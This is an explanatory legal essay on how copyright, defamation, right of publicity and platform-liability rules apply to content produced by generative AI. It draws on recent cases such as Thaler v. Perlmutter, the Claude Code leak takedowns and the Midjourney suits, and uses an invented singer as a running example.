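# Copyright, defamation, publicity and platform law when a machine produced the content

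## Four legal remedies and the person each one requires

People who are copied, lied about or imitated online most often turn to four areas of law. Copyright protects original works such as songs, photographs and articles against copying. Defamation law protects reputation against false statements. The right of publicity gives people control over certain uses of their name, face, voice or likeness. Intermediary liability rules determine when a website, search engine or other go-between is legally responsible for material that somebody else supplied. Legislators and judges built the core of these laws around people who write, speak, perform and upload. A growing share of new material now comes from generative models, which are computer programs that produce text, images, audio, video or code on request. When a program produced the disputed material, a rule that depends on a person may not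 apply to anyone.

### What each remedy gives, and to whom

A claimant (the person who complains) can ask for damages (money), an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) or removal of the material, which sometimes doesn't require a court.

Copyright has the fastest route to removal. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes the American procedure, which dates from 1998. The copyright owner or an agent sends a takedown notice to the host, the service that stores or displays the material. The notice identifies the work, the copy and where to find it, and the sender declares under penalty of perjury that they have the right to act for the owner. The host doesn't have to comply, but if it wants to keep its safe harbor, a shield against paying damages for its users' infringement, it must quickly remove the copy and tell the uploader. The uploader can answer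 with a sworn counter-notice, and the host then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court. The procedure is free and needs no lawyer, but only owners and their agents can use it. Someone who appears in a photograph that another person took usually cannot.

Defamation claims go through the courts and mostly yield money. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), in *Defamation*, lists the usual American elements: a false and defamatory statement about someone, publication to at least one other person, at least negligence on the defendant's part, and harm, which the law presumes for some kinds of accusation. Public figures must also prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A winning claimant can recover lost wages and other expenses, compensation for humiliation and, in limited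 circumstances, punitive damages. According to the Digital Media Law Project, an online legal guide, some states deny certain damages to claimants who never asked for a correction. American judges rarely order anyone to stop speaking before a court has found the statement false.

The right of publicity varies by state, and much of the world has no right by that name. Under California's Civil Code section 3344, anyone who "knowingly uses" another person's name, voice, photograph or likeness without consent, on products or to advertise or sell, owes that person the greater of $750 or their actual losses, plus the profits from the use. The winner also recovers legal fees. If a judge orders removal, the defendant normally has two business days to comply.

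Intermediary liability determines whether the claimant can pursue the host as well as the person who posted, but gives the claimant nothing directly. In the United States the main rule is Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code. It stops courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that another person or company provided, which blocks most defamation claims against hosts. The European Union exempts a host from liability if it does not know about illegal material and acts promptly once it does, so a complaint to a European host is worth sending. The copyright safe harbor is similar but covers only infringement.

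### Three jobs for a person

These rules use a person in three different ways, and much of the confusion about AI and liability comes from running them together.

Copyright exists only in what a human being created. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his program, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author, and the Copyright Office refused. Judge Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, upheld the refusal for the federal appeals court in Washington. She found that the Copyright Act, read as a whole, assumes a human author: copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, surviving relatives can exercise some of the author's rights, an owner transfers the copyright by signature, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything," she wrote. The Supreme Court declined to take the case, according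 to *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a note by the law firm Knobbe Martens, so the human-authorship requirement stands. If a work has no copyright, nobody can properly send a takedown notice for it.

To be at fault in defamation, a person must have known the statement was false, published it despite serious doubts, or been careless. T. Markus Funk and Hope Anderson, two lawyers at White & Case, wrote in Bloomberg Law's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) that the framework "presumes an identifiable human speaker". California's publicity statute also depends on a person's state of mind, because it requires them to act "knowingly". Many criminal laws on impersonation and sexual deepfakes similarly require knowledge or intent.

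The rules on hosts excuse a host from liability for content that an outside person supplied, which makes sense only if there is someone else to blame. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, Section 230 protects a service from liability for information that another person provided, but not for information that the service developed.

The effect of a missing person therefore depends on the role the law gives that person. Someone claiming copyright in a picture loses if it has no human author. A defamation claimant loses if nobody knew, or should have known, that the statement was false. But the claimant benefits if no outsider supplied the statement, because the company that displayed it cannot argue that someone else was the source.

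### How an output comes about, and who handles it

A language model normally generates its answer by sampling rather than looking up a finished one. Given a request, it computes a probability for every word or fragment of a word that could come next. The software draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. If the model assigns "fraud" a probability of 5 percent after the words "a court convicted her of", roughly one in twenty of the answers that reach those words will accuse her of fraud. Many image and audio generators start from random noise and refine it, so their results also vary from run to run. In most cases no file holds the output before somebody asks for it, so the provider has no original to delete as a newspaper would delete an article. However, models sometimes reproduce passages of their training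 data nearly word for word, and a provider can reduce or remove the randomness. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) contrasts these models with older voice assistants such as Alexa, which retrieve fixed answers. The complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, which Judge Adams (2026) allowed to proceed in Delaware, illustrates the variation. It lists 22 statements about one man from about two months of 2025, many of them accusing him of quite different things.

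There are usually several parties between a model and the public. The provider develops the model or offers it under its own name. The user prompts it. A user who then publishes the output is a poster, and the service that stores or displays the post is the host. *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025), a New York federal judge's ruling on two voice actors' claims, involves such a chain. The actors alleged that Lovo, the provider, sold a text-to-speech service with cloned voices, and that a paid subscriber used one to narrate a podcast episode, in which the actors recognized the voice. They also alleged that Lovo used the cloned voice in its own advertisements on YouTube, where Lovo was the poster and YouTube the host. The rule that applies to a company depends on which position it holds, and one company can hold two at once.

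### One singer, four remedies

Dora Tarrant is an invented singer, famous enough to count as a public figure. A user asks a chatbot about her. The chatbot answers that a court convicted her of fraud in 2019, which never happened, and includes a clip in which a convincing copy of her voice apologizes to her fans. The user posts both on a video site. The false conviction claim resembles a real case. rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026) reported that the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac had sued Google, alleging that an AI Overview, the machine-written summary above its search results, falsely identified him as a sex offender. A First Nation north of Halifax had confronted MacIsaac with the summary and cancelled a concert, but later apologized.

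Tarrant tries a takedown notice because it is quick, but she has to name a work of hers that the post copies. The fraud sentence copies nothing, and the voice probably doesn't either. American copyright in a sound recording covers the recorded sounds and leaves others free to imitate them, and Oetken dismissed the copyright claims against Lovo's clones for that reason. If the clip contained part of one of her records, or her lyrics, whoever owned those rights could send a notice. A sender who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing owes the resulting damages and legal fees. The absence of a human author has little to do with Tarrant's difficulty. It would matter if the provider or the user wanted to stop other sites from copying the clip, because nobody would own it unless a person had shaped it enough to be its author.

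Tarrant can establish most of her defamation claim, but fault is harder to prove. The sentence is false, it is about her, it damages her reputation by accusing her of a crime, and the user read it, which is enough for publication. In *Starbuck*, Adams restated the rule that a plaintiff suing an organization must eventually prove actual malice in the individuals responsible for the publication, not just in the organization in general. Nobody at the provider wrote the sentence about Tarrant, and probably nobody there had read it before she complained. Her letter of complaint may be the most valuable document in the case, because if the staff who could correct the system read it and do nothing, a jury can infer recklessness about the answers that follow. A court can examine the poster's state of mind, but a poster who honestly trusted the chatbot had no actual malice either. If the same answer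 had named Tarrant's accountant, a private person, the accountant would need to prove only negligence, and a company can be negligent in how it tests a product without any employee knowing of a particular sentence.

The clip raises a right of publicity claim. The Digital Media Law Project's *California Right of Publicity Law* notes that the word "voice" in California's statute covers a person's actual voice but not imitations. It cites a 1988 case that Bette Midler brought against Ford over a sound-alike in a commercial. The judges in that case still allowed Midler a separate claim under judge-made law. In New York, Oetken let the voice actors proceed under the state's Civil Rights Law. Lovo's people had allegedly bought the recordings, given the clones stage names and sold access to them, so the actors could easily point to human choices. A general-purpose model produced Tarrant's clip in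 response to one user's question. The provider's lawyers would argue that nobody "knowingly" used her voice, and that an answer in a chat window is not advertising. Tarrant's lawyers would reply that the provider charges for a product with her voice in it. That reply is much stronger if they can show that the provider knew its product made such clips.

Tarrant's defamation claim against the video site fails in the United States because a user supplied the post, and Section 230 protects the site even if it ignores her letters. In Europe, the site could lose its exemption by ignoring a letter. The chatbot's provider is in a weaker position, since the user contributed a question and the provider's own system produced the accusation. If the video site ran the chatbot itself and displayed the answer on its pages, it would be both host and provider and would have no outsider to blame. Section 230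 does not affect intellectual property law, and American courts disagree about whether a state right of publicity counts as intellectual property.

| Remedy | What it can give | Person the rule requires | What is missing in Tarrant's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright takedown | Removal by the host | A human author, whose work the claimant owns | A work of hers that the post copies; the clip itself probably has no author and so no owner |
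| Defamation | Damages, sometimes an injunction | Someone at fault: with actual malice if the claimant is a public figure, negligent if not | Anyone who knew or suspected that the sentence was false, at least until she complains |
| Right of publicity | Damages, profits, an injunction | Someone who uses the voice commercially, and in California does so knowingly | An employee who chose her voice |
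| Claim against a host | Damages or removal, if the host has no excuse | An outsider who supplied the content; the host needs this person, the claimant does not | For the video site, nobody: the user is the outsider. For the provider, the outsider is missing, which helps her |

### Companies are persons too

Many lawyers would say that the company behind a chatbot can be the person these remedies require. A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and pay damages, and courts have long held employers liable for what their employees do at work and manufacturers for what their machines do. On this view the chatbot is a product, and its maker is the speaker. Funk and Anderson advise companies to prepare to be treated this way. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), whose speakers include the law professor Eugene Volokh, treats a chatbot's invented accusations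 as a matter for ordinary defamation law and explains why a company cannot use Section 230 as a defense when its own model wrote them. A Munich court has already held Google directly liable for an AI Overview. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court did so because Google's system composed the false statements and Google controls the system.

The argument is strong wherever a claimant mainly needs a defendant. It resolves most of the difficulty over hosts, and it helps private individuals because a company can be negligent in its design and testing. It helps less with copyright. A company can be the legal author of work its employees make, but Millett held that a human being must have made the work in the first instance. Tarrant would also still face the actual malice rule, which requires her to find the particular people who knew. Legislators can create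 new legal persons, and Claims Journal (2026) reported that Delaware officials had proposed a form of company, the AIC, for firms that run autonomously. Such a company would give a claimant someone to sue, but a public figure would still have to prove that someone knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

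## Copyright takedown notices for works without a human author

The human-authorship requirement is easy to apply to a picture that no person shaped, but most pictures, songs and programs made with AI involve a person at some stage. In practice, it is hard to know how much that person must do before anyone can truthfully send a takedown notice. Thaler's case settled less of this question than its fame suggests, because he had told the Copyright Office that no person contributed anything creative.

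### The reasoning in Thaler

The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Millett inferred a definition from the provisions that use the word. She relied on those about lifespan, heirs, signatures and joint authors, and on the rule that an author owns the copyright from the moment the work exists, which requires someone able to own property. She also noted that unpublished works qualify regardless of the author's "nationality or domicile", and a machine has neither. Where Congress mentioned machines, it treated them as tools that their owners service and repair.

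Millett conceded that some human authors lack these attributes too. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, wrote books that qualified for copyright even though the law barred them from owning it. Her argument rests on the Act as a whole, and history supports it. The Copyright Office adopted a human-author rule in 1973, and a commission set up by Congress concluded in 1978 that a computer was an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter. The commission reasoned that a computer does only what a person directs it to do, which is a poor description of a generative model. That doesn't help Thaler much, because if the model isn't following directions, the person using it has a weaker claim to be the author, and the model still can't own anything.

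Thaler argued in the alternative that the machine was his employee, which made him the author. Millett answered that the Act says an employer is "considered" the author, meaning that a human employee's authorship passes to the employer, so the rule doesn't apply when no human made the work.

In Thaler v. Perlmutter, the D.C. Circuit did not decide whether the Constitution requires a human author, so it is unclear whether Congress could extend copyright to machine-made work by ordinary statute. The court also did not decide whether Thaler was the author because he built and ran the machine, since he raised that argument too late. It left open how much a program may contribute before its user stops being the author, which is the issue in almost every real dispute. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, without ruling on any of these questions.

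### How much a person has to contribute

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which does not bind the courts, states that copyright covers an AI output only where a person determined enough of its expressive elements, meaning the particular words, shapes and colors rather than the idea. As quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025), the Office found that, with "current generally available technology", prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors.

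The Office illustrated this with a prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, coloring, size, pose or expression, or the clothes under the robe. The program filled in all of these and added an unrequested human hand. The Office rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times changes the legal result, comparing each new attempt to rolling the dice again.

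People can still own copyright in what they add. If an artist uploads her own drawing and the program colors it, she keeps her rights in whatever remains visible of the drawing. Creative changes to an output and creative arrangements of outputs also qualify. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Copyright Office registered the text and the arrangement of the pictures but not the pictures, which came from the image generator Midjourney. In January 2025 it registered an image called *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, whose maker had generated dozens of small regions separately and fitted them together. The registration covers how the maker selected and arranged the regions, so someone else could lawfully reuse one of them.

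Jason Allen is challenging this test in a federal court in Colorado. His *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won the digital art prize at the state fair in 2022. He has said it took at least 624 Midjourney prompts, followed by work in Photoshop. The Copyright Office asked him to exclude the Midjourney elements from his claim and denied registration when he refused, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. Government lawyers argued in the Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Midjourney image had no copyright and that Allen's Photoshop changes were modest. The case was still undecided in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

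Allen's best argument compares Midjourney to a camera, and Thaler made a similar one. IPWatchdog's *Thaler Tells SCOTUS Refusing Copyright to AI-Generated Works Endangers Photo Copyrights, Too* (2025) covers Thaler's petition to the Supreme Court. In 1884 that court upheld the copyright in a posed photograph of Oscar Wilde, after a copier had argued that photographs were the product of a machine. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* explains that the justices found the picture to be the photographer's own "intellectual invention". Wilde's photographer chose the pose, the costume and the light, while Midjourney produced those elements from Allen's words. The harder comparison for the Copyright Office is a wildlife photographer who takes 600 frames of a bird and keeps one. She didn't choose the bird's pose either,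 yet nobody doubts her copyright. But she did choose where to stand, what to frame and when to press the shutter. A prompter can also pick a favorite at the end, but has no close equivalent to those other choices.

### What the sender of a notice declares

The sender of a takedown notice doesn't need to register a copyright first. Copyright arises as soon as the work exists, and American owners need to apply for registration only if they want to sue. So the sender can notify the host before any official has asked how the work was made. Section 512(c)(3) of the copyright statute lists six things the notice must contain.

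| What the sender must supply | What is wrong with it if no human authored the work |
|---|---|
| The signature of someone with authority from the owner of an exclusive right | There is no owner who could give that authority |
| The name or description of the copyrighted work | The work has no copyright |
| The location of the copy | Nothing |
| Contact details | Nothing |
| A statement of good-faith belief that the owner, the owner's agent and the law have not authorized the use | The law lets anyone copy the work, but an honest sender may not know that |
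| A statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner of an exclusive right | Both parts are untrue, but the threat of perjury attaches only to the part about authority |

The sender of a takedown notice need not name the work's author or mention AI. Applicants for copyright registration, however, must disclose AI-generated material unless it is trivial, under guidance the Copyright Office issued in March 2023. A false sworn statement is perjury only if the person swearing it does not believe it. Someone who generates a picture from a prompt and believes it is theirs can therefore send a false notice without committing perjury.

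The host has little reason to look beyond the notice. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which created the takedown procedure, a host is not liable to its user for removing material in good faith, but it risks losing its safe harbor if it refuses. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, wrote in *A Better DMCA Process* that it had been disabling content on any "complete and seemingly legally adequate" notice. It now tries to give users about one business day to fix the problem first, but its *DMCA Takedown Policy* makes an exception for notices alleging that a whole project infringes. Even if staff wanted to check, they could not tell from a picture or a file of code how much of it a person made. The pressure on hosts may ease somewhat, because Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) includes a Supreme Court opinion that limited internet providers'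 liability for infringement by their customers, and a company with less liability has less need of a safe harbor.

A person whose post was removed can object with a counter-notice. It must identify the material, state under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the host removed it by mistake, give a name, address and telephone number, and accept the authority of a federal court. Many people don't want to give their home address to someone who is already threatening them. They also can't object that the picture has no human author unless they suspect it, and they usually know less about its origin than the person who sent the takedown notice.

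After a counter-notice, the sender of the takedown notice must sue before the host's deadline for restoring the material to keep it offline. For an American work, the Copyright Office must first have registered or refused the claim, and the application form includes a question about AI. The Office charges $800 for a fast decision. A sender whose claim was refused may still sue, but must persuade a judge that the Office was wrong. A sender who does not sue has still kept the post offline for two weeks or more at almost no cost.

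Section 512(f) is supposed to deter false notices by making senders pay the user and the host for knowing misrepresentations. In the leading case, *Lenz v. Universal*, Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song, and Universal had it removed. The federal appeals court in San Francisco held in 2015 that senders must consider whether the law permits a use before stating that they believe it doesn't. But the court required only that the belief be sincere, even if it is unreasonable. Lenz and Universal settled in 2018, eleven years after she sued.

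The reasoning in *Lenz* should cover authorship too, because the law permits anyone to copy a picture that nobody owns. A studio would be liable if its lawyers had read the Office's report and it still sent notices for raw outputs without considering whether anyone owned them. Allen probably wouldn't be liable for sending a notice against someone selling prints of his picture, because he has been telling a federal judge since 2024 that he is its author. While his case is undecided, many other senders can say they honestly agree with him. Plaintiffs have rarely won under section 512(f). In 2015 a California court awarded about $25,000 against a man who had claimed copyright in a statement he gave to a student journalist, but he never appeared to defend himself.

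### A retouched image

Suppose Dora Tarrant, the invented singer, needs an album cover. Her designer prompts a program for a lighthouse in a storm and keeps one of forty results. He paints a rowing boat with a woman in it across the lower part of the picture, replaces the sky and draws the lettering, all by hand. He assigns his rights to Tarrant. On the Office's test, she owns the copyright in the boat, the sky, the lettering and the way they fit together, but not in the lighthouse.

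Suppose a shop prints the whole cover on T-shirts and sells them online. Tarrant's notice to the shop's host is accurate, since every shirt carries the designer's painting. A wallpaper site then posts a crop that contains only the lighthouse and the rocks. Tarrant could truthfully name the album cover as her copyrighted work in a notice to that site's host, but she would be wrong to call the crop an infringement, because it contains none of the designer's painting. A notice against a fan account that posts the designer's original output, which he shared while working, would be wrong for the same reason. All three hosts would receive the same form with the same cover attached, and they would very likely respond in the same way.

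If the designer had only sharpened the image and removed a smudge, Tarrant would own little or nothing. His layered working file is worth keeping because it separates his brushwork from the program's. Bigger disputes over unedited images are coming. May (2026), in *This weird legal case could change how we think of copyright forever*, expects far-reaching effects from a case over the "Italian Brainrot" characters, which are AI-generated meme creatures.

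### Code that a model wrote

The best-known dispute over code began at the end of March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published 512,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) describes how users copied the code to GitHub and Anthropic demanded its removal. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, or project folders, many of which were legitimate forks (personal copies) of a different repository that Anthropic had made public. Within hours Anthropic cut its request to one repository and 96 forks. One affected developer, known as Theo, had a fork with a small edit of his own and no leaked code, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

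The mistake over the forks had nothing to do with AI. Like overbroad notices before it, Anthropic's covered projects that didn't contain the code, and GitHub's system magnified the error. According to GitHub figures cited by Jenkins, 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories in 2025, about 18 per notice.

Separately, Anthropic may not have owned a copyright in all of the leaked code. Jenkins repeats a report that around 90 percent of Claude Code "is written with Claude Code". If that share held for the leaked files, people typed roughly 51,000 of the 512,000 lines. Anthropic's engineers presumably also chose what the program should do, but copyright doesn't cover functions or ideas. They may have designed its structure, which can count as creative arrangement, though judges disregard structure that efficiency dictates. They may also have rewritten much of the model's output, but nobody outside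 the company can tell. The notice form didn't clarify this in an earlier case either. When Anthropic (2025) complained to GitHub about another copy of Claude Code in March 2025, it stated that it had developed the original work but didn't say how.

The claim against complete copies of the leak still looks sound, because anyone who copied all the files also copied the human-written lines. It would be much weaker against someone who copied a single file that the model wrote entirely.

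Anthropic's claim would also be weaker against Claw-Code. Overnight, a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's Codex, a rival assistant, to rewrite the core of the program in Python. If the rewrite contains none of the original lines, Anthropic would have to show that it copied a structure that a human had created. Jenkins thinks Claw-Code is probably a derivative work, an adaptation that needs the owner's permission, but notes that nobody has tested this in court. Claw-Code was still online when she wrote at the end of April 2026. The code that Codex wrote may have no owner either. Open-source licenses depend on copyright, so a programmer who publishes machine-written code on the condition that others share their changes may be unable to enforce that condition.

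### Britain, China and Ukraine

Britain has protected works without a human author since the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. The author of a computer-generated work is whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation, and the copyright lasts 50 years. It isn't clear whether that person is the user who prompts a model or the provider that built it. British judges now require a work to reflect its author's own intellectual creation, which a work with no human author probably can't do, so the rule may protect nothing in practice. Claimants have rarely used it. The one well-known case, from 2006, concerned the screens of a pool video game, and the judge treated the programmer as the person who made the arrangements. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government said it would prefer to abolish the rule unless respondents could show that it had benefits.

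Chinese courts, like American ones, require a human author, but some are more willing to recognize the user of an AI program as that author. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled on a portrait of a young woman that a man surnamed Li had generated with Stable Diffusion and a blogger had used to illustrate a poem. The court held that Li's choice of prompts and settings made him the author, and awarded him an apology and 500 yuan, about $70. The American Copyright Office would very likely have refused to register the portrait. In 2025, however, a court in Zhangjiagang, near Shanghai, rejected a designer's claim to generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because she could not show the creative choices behind them. A claimant in China therefore needs a record of how the picture was made, and sending a takedown notice with only the finished picture as evidence is risky.

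Ukraine created a separate right, in force since January 2023, for material that a program generates without a person's direct participation. It is the only one of the three countries that has openly accepted that such material has no author and still given it an owner. The right lasts 25 years and belongs to the owner or licensed user of the program. It gives its holder economic control but none of an author's personal rights, such as the right to a credit. To qualify, the material must differ from existing works of its kind.

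British and Ukrainian rights in purely machine-made works are hard to use against hosts in the United States, where many of the largest are based. A takedown notice under section 512 asserts an exclusive right under American law, and the owner of a purely machine-made picture probably doesn't have one.

### Whether machine-made work should have an owner

Millett argues for leaving raw AI output free because copyright exists to encourage people to create, and a machine doesn't respond to encouragement. People who work with AI still have a reason to contribute to the result, since they can own what they add. According to the consultancy ML Strategies, the Copyright Office likewise concluded that nobody had made the case for extra copyright or a special new right. The large volume of AI-generated pictures and text in the United States, where raw outputs have no protection, also suggests that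 more protection isn't needed, although many of the people producing them may wrongly believe that they own them.

The takedown procedure is a further reason for caution about granting copyright in machine-made pictures. A photographer has to go somewhere to take a photograph, but a person with an image generator can produce thousands of pictures in a day. If each picture were copyrighted, its owner could have a stranger's post removed on an unchecked statement. Independent creation is a defense to infringement, so the owner couldn't lawfully stop people who made a similar picture on their own, but a host that receives a notice can't tell whether the posted picture was made independently.

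People who want a new right argue that it would protect investment. A small studio may spend months generating, testing and discarding material for a game, and a competitor can then copy all of it in an afternoon. The studio's arrangement of the material has some protection, but that is little help if the competitor takes only the characters. The present rule also rewards concealment, because an artist who admits that a program drew the picture loses the copyright, while one who stays quiet can send takedown notices for years before anyone asks. A short-term, openly declared right like Ukraine's would give people a reason to be honest about how they work.

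The concealment argument is the stronger of the two, because studios seem to be investing already. It depends on the new right being worth having but clearly worth less than full copyright. If the gap is wide, people will keep lying to get full copyright. A legislature could protect the studio's investment without adding to the unchecked removals by keeping the new right out of the notice procedure, so that an owner would have to convince a judge before a host took anything down.

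## Copyright claims against infringing model outputs

Authorship is not in doubt when a machine copies a work that a person made. Suppose Dora Tarrant wrote the lyrics to a hit song, and a chatbot prints all three verses, with two words changed, when a user asks for them. Tarrant owns the copyright, so she can truthfully sign the sworn part of a takedown notice, but she will have trouble with the part that requires the copy's location.

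### Why takedown notices miss most outputs

The safe harbor covers claims that arise "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user" of material on the host's system. Tarrant's user only typed a question, and the provider's system composed the copy. Providers can argue that they are still covered, because American judges have read the phrase broadly. In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York held that YouTube kept its protection when its software automatically converted uploaded videos into other formats, even though no user had asked for the conversion. But users had supplied those videos, whereas a user who requests lyrics does not supply them.

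A takedown notice must say where the infringing copy is, usually by giving a web address. Mass Law Blog's *A Postscript to my AI Series* (2024) explains that copyright owners can't do this for training data, because outsiders can't see it, and reports finding no major AI case that relied on the takedown provision. Outputs are also hard to locate, because each one appears in one person's chat window, the next person to ask gets a slightly different version, and Tarrant sees neither. *From safe harbours to AI harbours* (Lin and Guan, 2025) adds that data suppliers, developers and the companies that deploy a model may all have contributed to the copy, so it isn't obvious who should receive the notice.

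Some outputs do have a web address. The user may post the lyrics on a fan site or share the conversation as a link, and some image services show customers' pictures in a public gallery. Tarrant's notice works normally there. A provider that runs a gallery can probably claim the safe harbor for storing the pictures, but not for generating them.

Providers would still be unwise to ignore a letter about private outputs. If Tarrant registered the song in time, she can ask for statutory damages, which the court sets without proof of loss. The normal maximum is $30,000 per work, but it rises to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. A company that read her letter and did nothing will struggle to argue that its later copying was innocent.

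### Removing, blocking and retraining

Tarrant could ask for three different remedies, and an order granting one wouldn't provide the others. Removing the fan site's page deletes one copy of the song, but the chatbot could still reproduce it.

A provider can block a class of outputs by refusing prompts that name the song, or by comparing each answer with a stored copy of the lyrics before showing it. GitHub offers an output filter for its programming assistant, Copilot, which can suppress suggestions that match public code over roughly 150 characters. Prompt filters are easy to evade, and they sometimes fail even when the user isn't trying to evade them. The studios suing Midjourney allege that a prompt naming no character can still produce one of theirs, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. Output filters catch more, but they also block a review that quotes two lines of the lyrics.

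Changing the model is the most thorough remedy and the hardest to get. The developer can train a new model without the song, which is expensive, or adjust the existing one to suppress it, though researchers have often recovered material after such adjustments. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), other people's copies will not change.

In practice, claimants have obtained blocking through negotiation. Music publishers sued Anthropic in federal court over lyrics in 2023, and in January 2025 the judge approved an agreement that Anthropic would keep its lyric filters running during the case. The publishers could report failures, which Anthropic had to investigate. This is roughly a takedown procedure for outputs, but the publishers had to sue to get it.

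### Who makes the copy

In American law, anyone who makes an unauthorized copy directly infringes, whatever they knew or intended. Tarrant is therefore better off with her copyright claim than with her defamation claim, but she must still show that the defendant made the copy.

Judges call this requirement volitional conduct. The name is confusing because the test is more about causing a copy than wanting one. The requirement comes from a 1995 California case in which an internet company's computers had automatically copied a user's posts. The judge found that the company had not directly infringed, since the user had started the copying. In 2008 a federal appeals court applied the idea to Cablevision, a cable company whose customers recorded television programs on machines at its premises. The court held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording. It contrasted this with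 a shop where an employee operates the photocopier at a customer's request.

A chatbot is like Cablevision's recorder in that no employee acts on the request, but the copied material comes from a different source. The cable customer picked a particular program and the machine recorded it. Tarrant's user supplied a title, and the provider's system supplied three verses that the user may never have seen. In a 2014 dissent about the television streaming service Aereo, Justice Scalia drew a similar distinction between a copy shop, which lets customers decide what to copy, and a video-on-demand service, which chooses the films it offers. A provider that decides what goes into its training data looks more like the video-on-demand service, though it rarely chooses individual works and doesn't intend its chatbot to reproduce most of them.

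The Copyright Office's view of prompts helps claimants a little. If a prompt gives the user too little control over the expression to make the user its author, it is odd to call the user the only person who made the copy. But authorship and copying are separate tests, since someone who photocopies a novel makes a copy without being an author.

Whether the user or the provider did the copying probably depends largely on the request. If a user uploads a film still and asks the program to sharpen it, the user has supplied the protected picture, and the provider has a strong argument that the user is the copier. A user who asks for a famous character by name has chosen what to copy, but the model produces the image. If the prompt describes only a man in a dark helmet and the model returns a studio's villain, the user may not know that anything was copied, and the provider is the only plausible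 copier.

Providers can also cite a recent ruling on a computer-crime statute. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes Amazon's attempt to stop Perplexity's AI agent from acting on Amazon's site for customers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the user, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers. But the court was not interpreting copyright law, and a shopper who sends an agent to a named store has chosen more of the result than someone who types a vague prompt.

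If the user made the copy, Tarrant can still pursue the provider for its part in the user's infringement.

| Claim against the provider | Who made the copy | What the owner must show about the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | The provider | It caused the copying; its knowledge doesn't matter |
| Contributory infringement | The user | It intended people to use the service for infringement |
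| Vicarious infringement | The user | It could have controlled the infringement and profited directly from it |

The Supreme Court narrowed liability for contributory infringement in its March 2026 ruling on internet providers. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) reports that a monitoring company had notified Cox, an internet provider, of more than 160,000 instances linking its subscribers to alleged piracy. Cox warned and suspended some customers, but the music companies said this was too little. As quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, the justices held that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the company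 actively induced infringement or sold a service tailored to it. All nine justices agreed on the result, but Justice Sotomayor would have kept broader forms of secondary liability, according to the American Intellectual Property Law Association's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

If users make the copies, *Cox* makes a letter to an AI provider much weaker. Knowing that users infringe is no longer enough for liability, so Tarrant's complaint alone can't make the provider a contributory infringer. If the provider makes the copies itself, neither *Cox* nor the safe harbor protects it. Either way, the takedown procedure matters little, and the dispute depends on who made the copies.

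### The studios against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles in June 2025, and Warner Bros. later sued too. They mainly claim that Midjourney itself makes infringing copies, both when it trains its models and when it delivers pictures of their characters. In case Midjourney blames its subscribers, they also argue that it can keep their works out of its training data and control what subscribers prompt, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law. This alternative argument relies on vicarious liability, which *Cox* did not change. Midjourney will probably answer that customers pay the same subscription whether or not they generate pictures of Darth Vader. The studios can reply that people subscribe partly because Midjourney draws him so well.

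In July 2026 Midjourney asked the judge to throw out the contributory claim. Mealey's' *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reports its argument that there is no evidence it displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it. The studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims over deliberately promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Their strongest allegation is that Midjourney displays many of these outputs to attract customers. It would be much harder to prove that a general image generator is "tailored" to infringement, because many people use one for landscapes and logos. That would be easier to prove for a model adjusted to draw only Disney characters.

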